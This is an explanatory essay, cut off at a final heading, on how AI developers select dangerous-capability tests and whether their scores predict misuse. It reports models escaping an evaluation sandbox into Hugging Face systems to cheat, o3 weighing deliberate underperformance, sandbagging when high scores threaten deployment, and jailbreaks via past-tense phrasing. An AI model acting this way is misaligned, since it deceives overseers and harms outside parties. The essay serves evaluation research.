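# How AI developers choose tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether those tests predict misuse

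## What these tests are, and what it would mean for them to predict misuse

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model has abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable general-purpose models run these tests before release, mainly covering biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A developer usually runs many tests in each risk area, and the full set for an area is called a battery. The developer publishes the results and its judgment of the risk in a system card, a document released with the model.

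Test results affect how developers release models. In 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes these releases. Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, filters and account bans, that stop a capable model from giving dangerous help.

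A misleading test can lead a developer to release a dangerous capability to everyone with an account, or to withhold a safe and useful tool from biologists and security engineers. This is why people dispute how developers choose these tests and whether the results can predict later misuse.

### The main formats

The cheapest format is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, usually scored automatically, on which evaluators can compare models. In biology it often consists of written questions about laboratory work or the published literature. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an industry body's attempt at a common vocabulary, stresses that other people can repeat a benchmark and compare its results over time. But once leading models all score near the top, which is called saturation, the scores no longer distinguish between them.

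In an agent task, the evaluators give the model tools and a goal and see whether it reaches the goal by itself. For instance, they might give it a command line and a practice network with a planted weakness. The result depends heavily on the scaffolding, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools, stores its notes and lets it try again after a failure.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and probe the model for dangerous help, changing their approach as they go. They can find things that no fixed question set would, but the results vary with the people on the team, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reproducible results.

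The remaining format is the uplift trial, which uses human participants. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The trial measures it by comparing a group that has the model with a group that has, say, only a web search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that more such trials are needed because the important question is whether a model increases the harm its users can do, and searching its output for dangerous sentences does not answer that question. Uplift trials are slow and expensive because they need many participants with the right level of skill.

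All of these differ from a test of whether a model refuses. The Frontier Model Forum separates maximal capability evaluations, which evaluators run before safeguards are in place and with every available aid, from safeguard evaluations, which they run afterwards. A model can do very well on the first kind and refuse every dangerous request in the second. Mixing the two makes both results unreliable. For example, a model that refuses to answer a virology question scores as if it did not know the answer. Refusals are also easier to remove than abilities. Researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, and anyone who has a copy of the model can retrain it to stop refusing.

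### From a result to a release decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. Good threat models identify the bottlenecks, the steps that stop most would-be attackers. The evaluators then design proxy tasks to stand in for tasks that are too dangerous to carry out. Next, they try to get the model to do these proxy tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer responds, for example by delaying the release until it has dealt with the risk.

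Reaching a capability threshold triggers that action. The threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by the developer, at which stronger safeguards are required. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's definitions of its two thresholds. "High" covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers those that present a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route. The assessment faults OpenAI because only an internal group approves the threat models behind these thresholds.

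Such a definition contains no numbers, so even if a model answers 70 or 90 per cent of a question set correctly, somebody at the company must still decide whether that amounts to a significant increase in the risk of a severe harm. Some evaluators avoid part of this difficulty by comparing a new model with older ones, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists among the common types of assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers treat a threshold as a tripwire that ends in "do not release", while others attach a specific set of security measures to each level. It adds that companies often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for, which allows for weak testing and for improvements made after the test.

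A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complains more bluntly that developers publish results that often look strong, usually without explaining why those results indicate safety.

### The chain from a score to a harm

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Predictive validity is the degree to which its results forecast a later outcome, in this case misuse and the harm it causes. A test can have construct validity without predictive validity. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability assessments examine what a model can do and do not directly measure the risk it poses.

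A test score can fail to predict harm at any of five steps. The score must reflect a real ability, the ability must give uplift to the relevant kind of person, that person must attempt misuse, the attempt must succeed, and the success must cause damage.

A model's test score can overstate its ability. Models sometimes pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question from cues in the wording. If the questions and answers have leaked into the training text, a model can reproduce a solution that it could not have worked out. It can also exploit a loophole in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. The most extreme case so far came to light in July 2026. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, summarised in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated environment, entered the systems of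 the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat. A score from such a run doesn't measure ability at the intended task, though the break-in is strong evidence of hacking ability.

Scores can also fall far below a model's full ability when elicitation is weak. Elicitation is the work evaluators do, with prompts, tools and fine-tuning, to draw out that ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cyber testing. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of a class of memory errors in software. With better scaffolding and no retraining, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a more mundane version of the problem, in which an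 agent that could do the task fails because of an incidental obstacle and is recorded as unable to do it.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a passage from the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model that had been given questions from a dangerous-capability test and told that a high score might lead to the removal of the capability. The reasoning included the possibility that the task was a test and the option of doing badly on purpose. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would restrict their deployment. Such underperformance is called sandbagging. The prompts in these experiments gave the models a reason to underperform, so the results do not show how often sandbagging happens in an ordinary set of tests. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*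 (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has since called behaviour that undermines oversight a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and its research priorities include evaluations that still work on a model that can tell it is being tested.

Even if the score is accurate, whether the ability gives uplift depends on who is using it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, pictures each attacker on a ladder, with some rungs already in place (money, training, equipment, contacts) and a gate at the top where the harmful act becomes feasible. AI can add rungs, but an expert may already have the ones it offers, and a novice may gain several and still be far below the gate. The same model therefore changes the risk from a lone amateur and the risk from a well-equipped laboratory by different amounts.

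No test of a model measures how many people will try to misuse it. That number depends on people's motives, their fear of capture and whether an easier method is available. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a sophisticated group may prefer to pursue its aim directly rather than spend effort drawing the ability out of a model, at least until AI exceeds human skill or makes attacks cheap enough to run in bulk. Many people are drawn to fraud by money, but very few want to start a pandemic, so a forecast of attempts to start one depends on the behaviour of a handful of individuals.

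An attempt can fail because the person lacks materials or practical skill, or because the police or the developer notice it. The developer's safeguards also reduce the misuse that people later observe. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that biology tests arguably fail to measure important physical bottlenecks, though Epoch is unsure how much weight this objection deserves. Finally, a successful act does not always do much damage. Propaganda needs an audience to have an effect, and a company with good backups may recover from an intrusion in an afternoon.

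In the simplest model, expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average damage of a success. A capability test is mainly evidence about the chance of success. If an analyst's guess at the number of attempts is wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten too, however good the test is.

### Why low scores and high scores carry different weight

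Completing a hacking task proves that a model can do it. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have used poor prompts or allowed too few attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound. Yet developers often need the upper bound. When they release a model without special safeguards, they commonly rely on rule-out evidence, which is a model's poor test results taken as a reason to believe that it cannot give dangerous help.

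Failing a proxy task, one that stands in for the dangerous task, is reassuring only if nobody could do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* spells out this condition. A high score on the proxy is alarming only if the ability it shows is enough, or nearly enough, to do the dangerous task. Few tests meet both conditions. Basic virology questions plausibly meet the first, since a model that fails them would make a poor tutor for a weapon-maker, but passing them shows only basic knowledge. A full intrusion into a realistic network meets the second because it is close to a real attack, but a model that fails may still save a human attacker days of work.

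As models improve and pass the easier tests, developers can no longer use those tests to rule out danger, but passing them doesn't prove that the models are dangerous. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 were in this position.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that a low score can be trusted further for misuse than their general conclusion suggests. Evaluators need to be better than attackers at finding what a model can do, but they do not need to find everything. They have some advantages, including versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it, while the public has only monitored access. These advantages may well be enough against amateurs, but it is doubtful that they are enough against a state. They largely disappear if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the developer publishes them. They also shrink over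 time as users find better tools for the same model.

### The evaluation gap

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that a model's performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. They attribute the gap to benchmarks that do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, to the weak relation between benchmark scores and behaviour in use, and to the fact that no one can anticipate every way a system used by so many people can go wrong.

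In their clearest example, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. The warmer models' benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. In a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers over more than 300,000 real interactions.

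These studies looked at ordinary users and unintended errors, and nobody in them was trying to cause harm. They show that a benchmark can miss a large change in behaviour, which is a reason to doubt any forecast based on benchmarks alone. That a similar gap exists between test results and misuse is an inference from these related cases. Tests could also err in either direction. Bengio and colleagues think that tests often overstate practical usefulness, because real tasks are messier than test items, but they also warn that testing could miss dangerous abilities. A developer therefore cannot correct for the gap by raising or lowering every score by a standard amount.

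### How many cases it takes to check a forecast

The direct way to establish predictive validity would be to record models' test scores and later check whether the higher-scoring models were involved in more harm. Whether that can work depends on how often the harm occurs.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a certain kind of mass-casualty attack happens once every 20 years on average, and new AI models double that rate to once every 10 years. If attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* attacks in a period: P(*k*) = μ^*k* · e^(−μ) / *k*!, where μ is the average number of attacks expected in that period. Over 10 years, μ is 0.5 at the old rate and 1 at the doubled rate.

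| Attacks in ten years | Chance at the old rate | Chance at the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 37% |
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 8% | 18% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 8% |

A decade with no attacks is the most likely outcome at the old rate, and it happens more than a third of the time at the doubled rate. Someone who started with even odds that the rate had doubled, and then saw ten years without an attack, should still put the chance of a doubling at about 38 per cent. If there had been one attack, the figure would be 55 per cent. A statistician who accepts at most a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would need to see at least three attacks in the decade, which would happen only 8 per cent of the time even if the rate had doubled. A four-in-five chance of detecting the doubling would require roughly 180 years of records.

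The real situation is worse, because nobody knows the old rate exactly and developers replace their models every few months. A tenfold increase would be easier to detect, since it would bring about a seven in eight chance of three or more attacks within ten years, but the question would be settled only after those attacks had happened.

A type of fraud might have 5,000 reported cases a year, again an invented figure. Under the same assumptions, the yearly count would vary at random by about 71, the square root of 5,000. A doubling would be visible within a week, and a rise of only 5 per cent, or 250 cases, would clearly exceed the random variation after a year. Real frauds come in waves and reporting habits change, so the true variation is larger. Investigators would also have to show that AI caused the rise, but they would have thousands of cases to search for evidence of its use. They could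 also compare the tasks that offenders gave to models with the tasks on which those models had scored well. Much the same is true of computer intrusions. However, Ziosi and colleagues warn that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and may over-represent the cases that drew publicity.

No such record exists for a pandemic weapon. Researchers can still test the early links of the chain experimentally, for example by checking whether models with higher scores give volunteers more uplift on harmless tasks. To estimate the number of attempts and their success, they have to rely on structured expert judgment. Ziosi and colleagues note that the proper use and limits of this method for frontier AI are still underexplored.

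## How developers say they choose their tests

The fullest account of how developers select tests comes from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In April 2025 it described its members' practices for assessing dangerous capabilities in general terms, without attributing methods to any one company. The account is therefore better evidence of what developers consider good practice than of what any of them did with a particular model.

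### From comparison to simulation

Of the three methods it describes, the relative capability assessment takes the fewest resources. The developer runs the same benchmarks on the new model and on one it has already judged. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model it considered safe without special safeguards, the developer concludes that the new one is safe without them too. If the new model is about as capable as one that did need safeguards, the developer can release it with the same safeguards. Either way, any mistake in the developer's earlier judgment carries over to the new model.

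A bottleneck assessment tests for specific abilities that would get an attacker past a step where most attackers fail. For example, if experts believe novices lack the laboratory skill to make a biological weapon, the developer tests whether the model can get a novice through laboratory procedures. If it can't, the developer concludes that this obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model.

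In a threat simulation assessment, people or the model work through a harmless imitation of a large part of an attack. For biology, the developer might run an uplift trial in which novices attempt a series of tasks. For cyber, the model might have to find an unknown flaw in a test environment and build a complete attack on it without human guidance. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which step is the bottleneck. It also measures the size of the effect, which helps it estimate the risk and judge whether its planned safeguards are enough.

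Many models never undergo these assessments. Some developers exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless the models are specialised, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers also usually exempt models they expect to stay well below the frontier on general reasoning tests.

With other models, the developer moves to a more demanding assessment when a less demanding one is inconclusive. A model that outscores all its predecessors may need no further testing if it is far from a capability threshold. Close to a threshold, a small gain in score could mean a significant gain in dangerous ability, so the developer tests bottlenecks. Many developers also decide in advance on a rise in scores, or a length of time, that will trigger fuller testing regardless. If the model gets past every bottleneck that experts can identify, the developer can run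 a threat simulation or add safeguards as a precaution. The Forum calls this sequence a conceptual framework and says that developers often run different kinds of test in parallel.

A developer that adds safeguards at that last step no longer needs a simulation to justify releasing the model, so the most capable models may never go through the most realistic test.

The Forum says the choice of method depends partly on resource constraints, the abilities the developer expects the model to have, and how the developer plans to release it. A relative assessment takes days, while a bottleneck assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early results look worrying. The Forum calls uplift trials "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers can run them for every model. It suggests running them periodically instead, to measure the risk from AI models in general,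 and applying the results to representative models. A developer that does this has to assume that the results from one model still hold for the next.

### The criteria for picking a test

For relative assessments, developers look for benchmarks that correlate strongly with broad abilities such as mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding. If general ability is a good guide to ability in a dangerous field, developers do not have to test every part of that field. The Forum's examples include GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and two more specialised benchmarks. LAB-Bench covers practical tasks in biology research, and WMDP tests knowledge that might interest someone planning biological, chemical or cyber misuse.

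This approach can miss a model that improves in one narrow area while its general scores barely change, and the Forum looks to domain experts to identify such cases. Also, if two tests both mainly track general ability, a developer that has run one learns little more about weapons by running the other.

The other two statistical criteria are that the benchmark should have low saturation, meaning that models don't already score near the maximum, and that its results should change little when questions are reworded. Evaluators check the effect of wording by asking for the same knowledge in several ways.

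To choose a bottleneck test, developers start with experts, who use historical cases and their own analysis to identify the barriers that have stopped attackers. The test must be a reliable proxy for the ability that would remove the barrier. The Forum points out that testing for help with building a weapon differs from testing for help with stealing one. Evaluators also gauge a test's difficulty by how well people of known skill do on it. OpenAI, for instance, compared a model's performance on virology troubleshooting questions with that of medical professionals.

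Developers often use expert performance as the threshold for ruling out risk. If a novice with the model does far worse than an expert on the key technical tasks, the developer takes this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes people well below expert level do not pose an unacceptable risk. Developers can also test the wrong bottleneck. A model that fails at devising new biological threats may still help an attacker in untested ways. An attacker can also combine two models that each fail alone.

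The main criterion for threat simulations is realism, within the limits of law and safety. Even a realistic simulation omits some obstacles, because the organisers give participants a goal, materials and a laboratory that a real attacker would have to find.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, however, that benchmark validity is "often under-assessed" in practice, which makes it hard to know whether scores measure the intended abilities or risks. Its earlier brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, described the measurement of AI safety as "still relatively immature".

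### How developers choose the risk areas

Before choosing any test, a developer decides which dangers to test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, contains explicit criteria for this. OpenAI makes an area of ability a "Tracked Category", which it measures for every release the policy covers, if the risk meets five conditions:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
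- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track" the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** the same kind of attacker could not cause the harm at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and without frontier AI.
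- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the event has happened.

The list in OpenAI's framework has three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework.

Because a risk must be measurable for OpenAI to track it, the list of tracked risks depends partly on which tests are available. Risks that fail one of the conditions can go on a separate list of "Research Categories", for which OpenAI works on threat models and tests but has not committed to taking measurements at every release. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on that list. OpenAI has since explained that much of the relevant information is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Within the tracked area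 that covers biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons as well.

Two of the other conditions, that a harm be very severe and that it be net new, affect whether anyone can check the tests against later events, because a harm that meets both has, almost by definition, not happened yet. In a footnote, OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks but adds that it may need safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". The criteria therefore tend to select areas with no past cases to check a test against. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, since OpenAI's "High" threshold there concerns automating attacks that people already carry out.

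According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in it. The article adds that much of the framework dates back to 2023. The following month, OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds, announcing in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

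Google DeepMind says it first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then defines each threshold as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in that way. This description comes from version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated machine-learning research, and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

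METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had one threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy CBRN weapons and a higher one for helping state weapons programmes. Anthropic has since moved to version 3, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further updates to the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

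Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version relies on flexibility and on Anthropic making a "strong argument" about risk. He thinks outsiders mainly have to trust Anthropic, since it can change the policy's contents at any time. The misalignment section of the August report is an example of this kind of argument. Anthropic builds its case there from eight numbered claims, one of which rests partly on its experience with earlier models.

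An argument of this kind can leave the role of an individual test unclear. In November 2026 Mowshowitz reviewed the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, expert teams used the model on research scenarios, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed the decision.

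Outside evaluators now have more opportunity to question such decisions. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

### What the published policies share

METR compared the policies of twelve companies in December 2025. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine define capability thresholds, nine say when or how often they will run evaluations, and seven say they intend to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. The most common threat models are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only some companies also test for persuasion or for a model's ability to copy itself and keep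 itself running.

The companies disagree about how much weight to give test scores. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds, arguing that the science is young and that the company needs flexibility across different models and contexts.

Even policies that cover the same danger set different thresholds, and these differences affect which test would be suitable. The table compares four threshold definitions for biological weapons and related threats, as METR quotes them.

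| Threshold | Who gains the ability | Compared with | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | People with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (version 2.2, since replaced) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | No baseline in the definition | Create or obtain CBRN weapons, and deploy them |
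| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 (version 3.0) | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Microsoft, "High" | Experts, or people of medium skill | No baseline in the definition | Develop and deliver a novel threat (experts) or a known one (medium skill) |

An uplift trial that lets the comparison group use last year's chatbot would measure how much the newest model adds to it. OpenAI's definition uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline, so such a trial would not measure uplift as OpenAI defines it, and would probably give a smaller figure than one that did. Google DeepMind's threshold is an amount of expected harm, so the company has to combine its test results with a judgment about how many people will attempt an attack. Anthropic's older definition includes deployment as well as production, so a test of laboratory work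 alone would cover only part of it.

### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now affect these choices. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to developers that sign it. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires them to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they have identified. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, but developers may add other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached.

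Under this last condition, a developer whose model reaches the highest tier has to define a higher one, and then needs a way to measure whether the model has reached that too. The developer could not keep using a saturated benchmark for this.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for their most advanced models. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In the provision METR quotes, the developer chooses the thresholds and how to assess them.

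Neither provision prescribes a particular test. The rules affect the list of risks more visibly. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. Its four risk areas are cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also sets a much lower bar for severity than the *Preparedness Framework*, since it includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident.

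OpenAI may not test every area on this list before release. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may address the risk better than evaluations beforehand. It describes its tests for the other areas as proxies, and sets in advance the performance levels that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold. It accepts that some of these tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model has one. Its final decision is a "holistic judgment" that also takes into account expert red-teaming, outside evaluations and the quality of the test methods.

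### Anthropic's advice of November 2026

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends how to design, run and report tests, based on the company's experience. It mainly covers safety evaluations, which differ from the tests discussed so far in this section. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, "rather than measuring specific capabilities". Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests are one example.

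Anthropic wants developers to first define exactly what behaviour they are testing, and to involve measurement specialists as well as subject experts. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that a result can change with small design choices, such as the order of the answer options and whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended. Anthropic also recommends that developers report statistical uncertainty and record the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

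Anthropic's discussion of construct validity centres on refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail to support a user in crisis. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. It also advises testing whole conversations, because people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually. In Anthropic's method, as Kumari describes it in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, one AI model plays the user and responds to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

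Kumari also describes the problems Anthropic sees in automated grading, where one AI model scores another's answers. The grader may favour longer responses, or rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also includes a warning. Anthropic addresses this by checking the grader against human experts. This makes the scores better reflect what experts think of the answers, but it doesn't show whether the answers would lead to harm.

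### Whether a test needs a record of predicting harm

None of the criteria above requires a test to have predicted harm in the past. The Forum asks for benchmarks that correlate with general ability, which a developer can establish without any data on misuse. OpenAI comes closest by requiring that tests "closely track" the potential for harm, but this condition does not include a comparison with past harm. METR's list of nine common elements does not include such a comparison either, and the European and Californian provisions it quotes do not call for one.

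The companies do plan other kinds of validation. OpenAI wants automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and "periodic deeper dives" to validate those tests. The Forum suggests using threat simulations to calibrate bottleneck tests, by finding out what bottleneck test score corresponds to success in the simulation. Both methods compare one test with another, so neither measures who attempts misuse or what damage follows.

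Evidence from actual use plays a less formal role in choosing tests. OpenAI lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, and the Forum says that watching how people use earlier models may inform later tests. Neither practice requires a developer to drop a test that has failed to predict misuse.

Leaving such a condition out is understandable. It would disqualify every test for pandemic weapons, where no such record exists. Even for common crimes, a record takes time to build up, and the demand for low saturation makes this harder. Developers replace a benchmark once the leading models have mastered it, which ends the series of scores that could have been compared with later misuse.

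These reasons are weaker for harms that leave frequent evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* has already made this type of comparison for another purpose, checking models' scores on tests of whether they behave as intended against their behaviour in real use. Models that scored better also tended to behave better in use, so the tests helped show which model was safer. The absolute rates were less reliable. To the researchers' surprise, models that often reasoned about what a test required of them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. A similar study of cyber tests would need records of attempted misuse for each model, and OpenAI already investigates misuse of its products.

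## Cost, reputation and imitation: the evidence on why tests are chosen

Developers' published criteria for choosing tests concern relevance, realism and difficulty. Saving money and time, protecting the company's reputation, and copying rivals may matter as much. Outsiders know most about the first of these motives, because some organisations have published budgets and schedules. They have to infer the other two mainly from what companies publish and from small sets of interviews.

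### What the tests cost

In a post for METR, Luca Righetti compared the cost of a laboratory uplift trial with the costs of two biology benchmarks, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments). Righetti had helped to run the trial with the research organisation Active Site. In it, 153 novices attempted basic molecular biology tasks over eight weeks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant.

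| | Cost to create | What it takes to test another model |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | About $0.4 million (an estimate) | Run the questions again |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | Run the questions again |
| Active Site trial | $1.9 million | Run a new trial, or add the model to one already planned |

Righetti concludes that cost is less of a barrier to trials than people assume. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that tests AI models, sees a "cost cliff" between benchmarks and trials. Its *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* says a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large enough uplift study costs millions. The Virology Capabilities Test falls within the range for benchmarks, but LAB-Bench cost far more than that, and more than the trial.

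The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Righetti compares the costs of creating each kind of evidence. A developer that uses somebody else's benchmark pays only to run its questions. SecureBio says this costs a fraction as much as creating the benchmark, though the bill can still be significant if the model does a lot of computation for each answer. For a company deciding how to test its next model, a new trial therefore does cost much more than an existing benchmark.

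Righetti accepts that being able to re-use a benchmark is an advantage, but thinks it is short-lived. Much of a benchmark's value for safety came from showing that models did worse than experts, and models now overtake the experts on most benchmarks within months. SecureBio says benchmarks typically last for a few generations of models, and that even a saturated one can be informative. Trial results also go out of date quickly, because a company may have a new generation of models two months after a trial ends.

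Righetti and SecureBio both recommend combining trials with benchmarks. Righetti wants trials perhaps twice a year, with benchmarks covering the models released in between. At the price of the first trial, two a year would cost $3.8 million, or $760,000 each if five companies shared the cost. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one trial a year. It suggests studying the records of how participants used the AI, then looking for benchmark tasks on which models succeed and fail in the same places as they did in the trial. With such tasks, researchers could estimate uplift for each new model at roughly a tenth of the cost of a trial.

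According to Righetti, the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled people, especially people who can organise a trial. Four people worked on the Active Site study for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants before the eight-week trial could begin. He expects later trials to go faster because the organisers have learned a lot. Neither Righetti nor SecureBio is neutral, since he was advertising jobs at Active Site in the same post and SecureBio has an interest in the kind of test it defends. But each also recommends the other's kind of evidence.

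Practical difficulties may also affect whether a trial tests novices or experts. Righetti says that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Such studies also need closer oversight because the research itself could be dangerous. Developers could therefore collect good evidence about novices and very little about experts, even if they thought experts were the greater danger.

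None of these figures shows a company turning down a test because of its price. The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to admitting this when it states that resource constraints partly determine which method a developer uses.

### The time before a release

The evidence on time is stronger. Righetti says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment. The laboratory work alone in the Active Site trial would take longer than that. Companies launched four new frontier models during the trial.

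Outside evaluators often have even less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that evaluators who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had access for a week or less. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The Active Site participants had eight weeks, or 40 business days.

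Charnock and colleagues also explain that evaluators with three weeks or less can use public benchmarks and basic prompting to find obvious problems, but usually can't design a new method, build software suited to the model or repeat a test that failed. A short deadline therefore favours existing tests, whether or not they best suit the danger in question. These limits apply less to a developer's own staff, who can start work on unfinished versions of the model.

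Developers have reasons to keep the testing period short. Their employees have to supervise outside evaluators, and a longer test may delay the launch. The model may also change so much during those 20 days that the evaluators test a different version from the one the public receives.

Experts described the same pressure before the European code existed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in Britain, interviewed 16 people from AI developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society for *Under the radar?* (2024). Some said that evaluators might finish only after their results had become redundant. One interviewee at a developer said that pressure to release models quickly made it harder to push back and get evaluations taken seriously. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the short access periods that companies have since disclosed.

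Still, the developer sets the release date, so a deadline explains why a company does not run a year-long study between training and launch, but not why it failed to begin one a year earlier. Righetti's programme of regular trials would avoid this problem by separating the trials from individual launches. He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, a developer that hosts the model can tighten its safeguards, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

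### What companies advertise

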